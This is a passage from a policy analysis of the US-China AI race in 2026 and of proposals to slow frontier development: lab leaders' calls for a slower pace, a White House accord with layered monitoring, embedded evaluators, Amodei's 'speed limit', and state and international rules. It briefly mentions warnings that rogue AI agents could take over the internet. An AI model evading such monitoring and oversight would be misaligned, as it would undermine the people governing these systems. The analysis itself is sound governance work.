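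Other critics of the China argument say that racing defeats its own purpose. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race makes catastrophe more likely and safety research less likely to succeed, and that the winner may not gain lasting control over the loser. If an American lab loses control of a system it built in a hurry, the United States gets little benefit from having built it first. A faster American program also gives China a reason to speed up.

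This reply depends on how dangerous the race is. Someone who thinks an accident very unlikely and Chinese dominance disastrous could reasonably prefer to race. A government will accept a more dangerous program the more it fears coming second. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes the fewest precautions for any given lead.

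China says it wants to cooperate on AI governance and objects to treating it as a contest that China must not be allowed to win (Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026)). This statement is weak evidence of what China would do, because a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. The United States has hardly tested the offer. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president rejected working together, even after some progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. But the two governments have taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

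### The September calls for a slower pace

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development (Berkowitz). That morning, Dario Amodei published an essay saying that labs must improve their models more slowly. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months. Musk responded that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

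Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside the labs, having democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace of AI development, and coordinating with China (Amodei). Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two needed governments to act.

The statements may have made the labs trust each other a little more, because each leader now knew the others had publicly backed a slowdown. But the four leaders had not agreed on how much to slow down, when to start or how to check compliance. Berkowitz also saw a less noble reason for them to speak up, since Congress might otherwise impose tougher rules. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

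Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This removed one source of pressure, but OpenAI still needed money. By the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit) or an election stunt (Berkowitz).

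Sacks's dare to slow down alone is a poor test of whether the labs mean what they say. A lab in a stag hunt sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but still goes fast if it expects its rivals to go fast. His suspicion is reasonable, though, because a company worth a trillion dollars can bear rules with high fixed costs more easily than a start-up can. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also said that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi and colleagues). The labs' lobbying would be better evidence of their sincerity than whether one of them slows down alone.

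### The White House accord

The US government had chosen voluntary measures before the September calls. In August it agreed with leading AI companies on a framework that lets it review frontier models, but it kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

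1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for help with weapons and for unauthorized hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

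The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, though it mentions that turning the steps into law might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

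Other dangerous industries have tried policing themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a program run by US chemical companies, with an institute that the nuclear power industry set up to inspect its own reactors. Experts generally consider the institute more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can punish operators, while Responsible Care had no such backing, and the accord has none either.

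Gan uses the model of three racing labs to estimate how much the accord could achieve by getting labs to do more safety work. The table shows what happens if every lab has to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety.

| Computing power spent on safety | Racing labs' spending on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
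| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Under Gan's formulas, a safety share of 25% would lower the risk to about 46% if the labs kept capability research at 50%. But the labs speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive instead.

Five times as much safety work still removes more than a fifth of the risk, which would be a big achievement for a voluntary accord. This accord will probably deliver less, because it doesn't require labs to spend any particular share on safety.

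Gan's model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. An auditor who stops a careless release, or makes a lab fix a hole in a test environment, could reduce danger without any change in spending.

Fudenberg and Koh suggested that audits could also help labs trust each other, another effect Gan's model can't show. The accord's audits are unlikely to build that trust, because the auditors check safety controls rather than speed, and companies don't have to publish the results.

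### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

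OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits protect trade secrets, but they can also hide the evidence a competitor would most want to see when deciding whether to slow down. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November assessment hid evidence of this kind.

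METR might be able to get around this, because it works inside both companies. It could tell each lab whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how either builds its models. The labs would first have to agree on a limit, and they would have to trust METR, which depends on them for access. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because the law guarantees their access.

### Amodei's proposal for binding rules

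On November 30 Amodei proposed that Congress require outside evaluators and a slower pace of development by law. His essay sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing frontier development as a whole. He would also let the government block risky training. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

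Under the speed limit, the most specific part of Amodei's plan, a lab that trains a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

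Having labs wait before using a new model for research targets the feedback loop that worries people most, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. A wait is also easier to check than a limit on research spending, because an evaluator inside the lab can see when training ended and when researchers began using the model. But a lab can meanwhile continue its research with older models, so a 60-day wait would probably delay the next model by less than 60 days.

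The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop altogether. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. If Anthropic alone took that much longer and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to about 73%. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each generation would add 12 to 18 months. If every lab took 12 months longer, the chance would fall to 47%. Most of the difference comes from the longer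 delay and from every lab sharing it, so Anthropic's experiment is useful mainly as a trial run for a law.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that any lab's shares will fall if it mentions slowing down. Investors may also have thought the wait was too short to matter.

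The proposal was received coldly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that Sacks again called it regulatory capture. Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Stanton expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

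### What would binding rules change?

Three states have passed laws for large AI developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law that also takes effect in January 2027 will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

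Each measure changes a different part of a lab's decision:

| Measure | What it changes for a lab | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Rivals and the public learn its safety plans and serious incidents | No |
| Illinois law | Outsiders also check what it says, from 2028 | No |
| Liability | It pays for some of the harm it causes | No |
| Amodei's proposal | It loses less by waiting, because its US rivals must wait too | Yes |
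| Britain's proposed compact | It learns more about labs in other countries | Not in the plan so far |

The state laws mostly help labs trust each other. A lab that can read a rival's safety framework, and knows that an auditor has checked it, has less reason to assume the worst about that rival. The laws do little to reduce what a lab gains by going fast. The maximum New York fine for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which came to about $184 million a day.

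A fine would have to be far larger to slow a lab down by itself. In Gan's model, a lab under the common rule gains 2.75% of its expected value by arriving a month early and loses only 0.08% to the added danger. A regulator would have to fine it about 2.67% of that value for the first month. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $47 billion. The figure is illustrative, because a company's market value isn't the same as its stake in the model. But this may help explain why Amodei proposes a mandatory wait and the power to block training, rather than a fine for moving faster.

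Liability also doesn't reduce the reward for being first, so a lab that expects to win that reward before anyone sues may still prefer to hurry.

State AI laws may not last, because some Republicans want Congress to suspend them. One House bill would impose a temporary moratorium on state AI regulation (Common Dreams). Even if the laws survive, a single state would struggle to slow the labs. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally move, so governments that regulate alone may end up competing to have the loosest rules.

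An international agreement could prevent that kind of competition. On November 30, the day Amodei published his proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

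The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could cover the countries that matter most. Disclosure and independent checks would also give each country some evidence of what the other's labs were doing, which would be necessary for any later limit on speed. But White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has said that the Trump administration will "totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments moving further apart on the subject during 2026. Britain could start with other countries and hope that the United States and China join later, but until the United States joins, the compact would not cover the leading labs based there.
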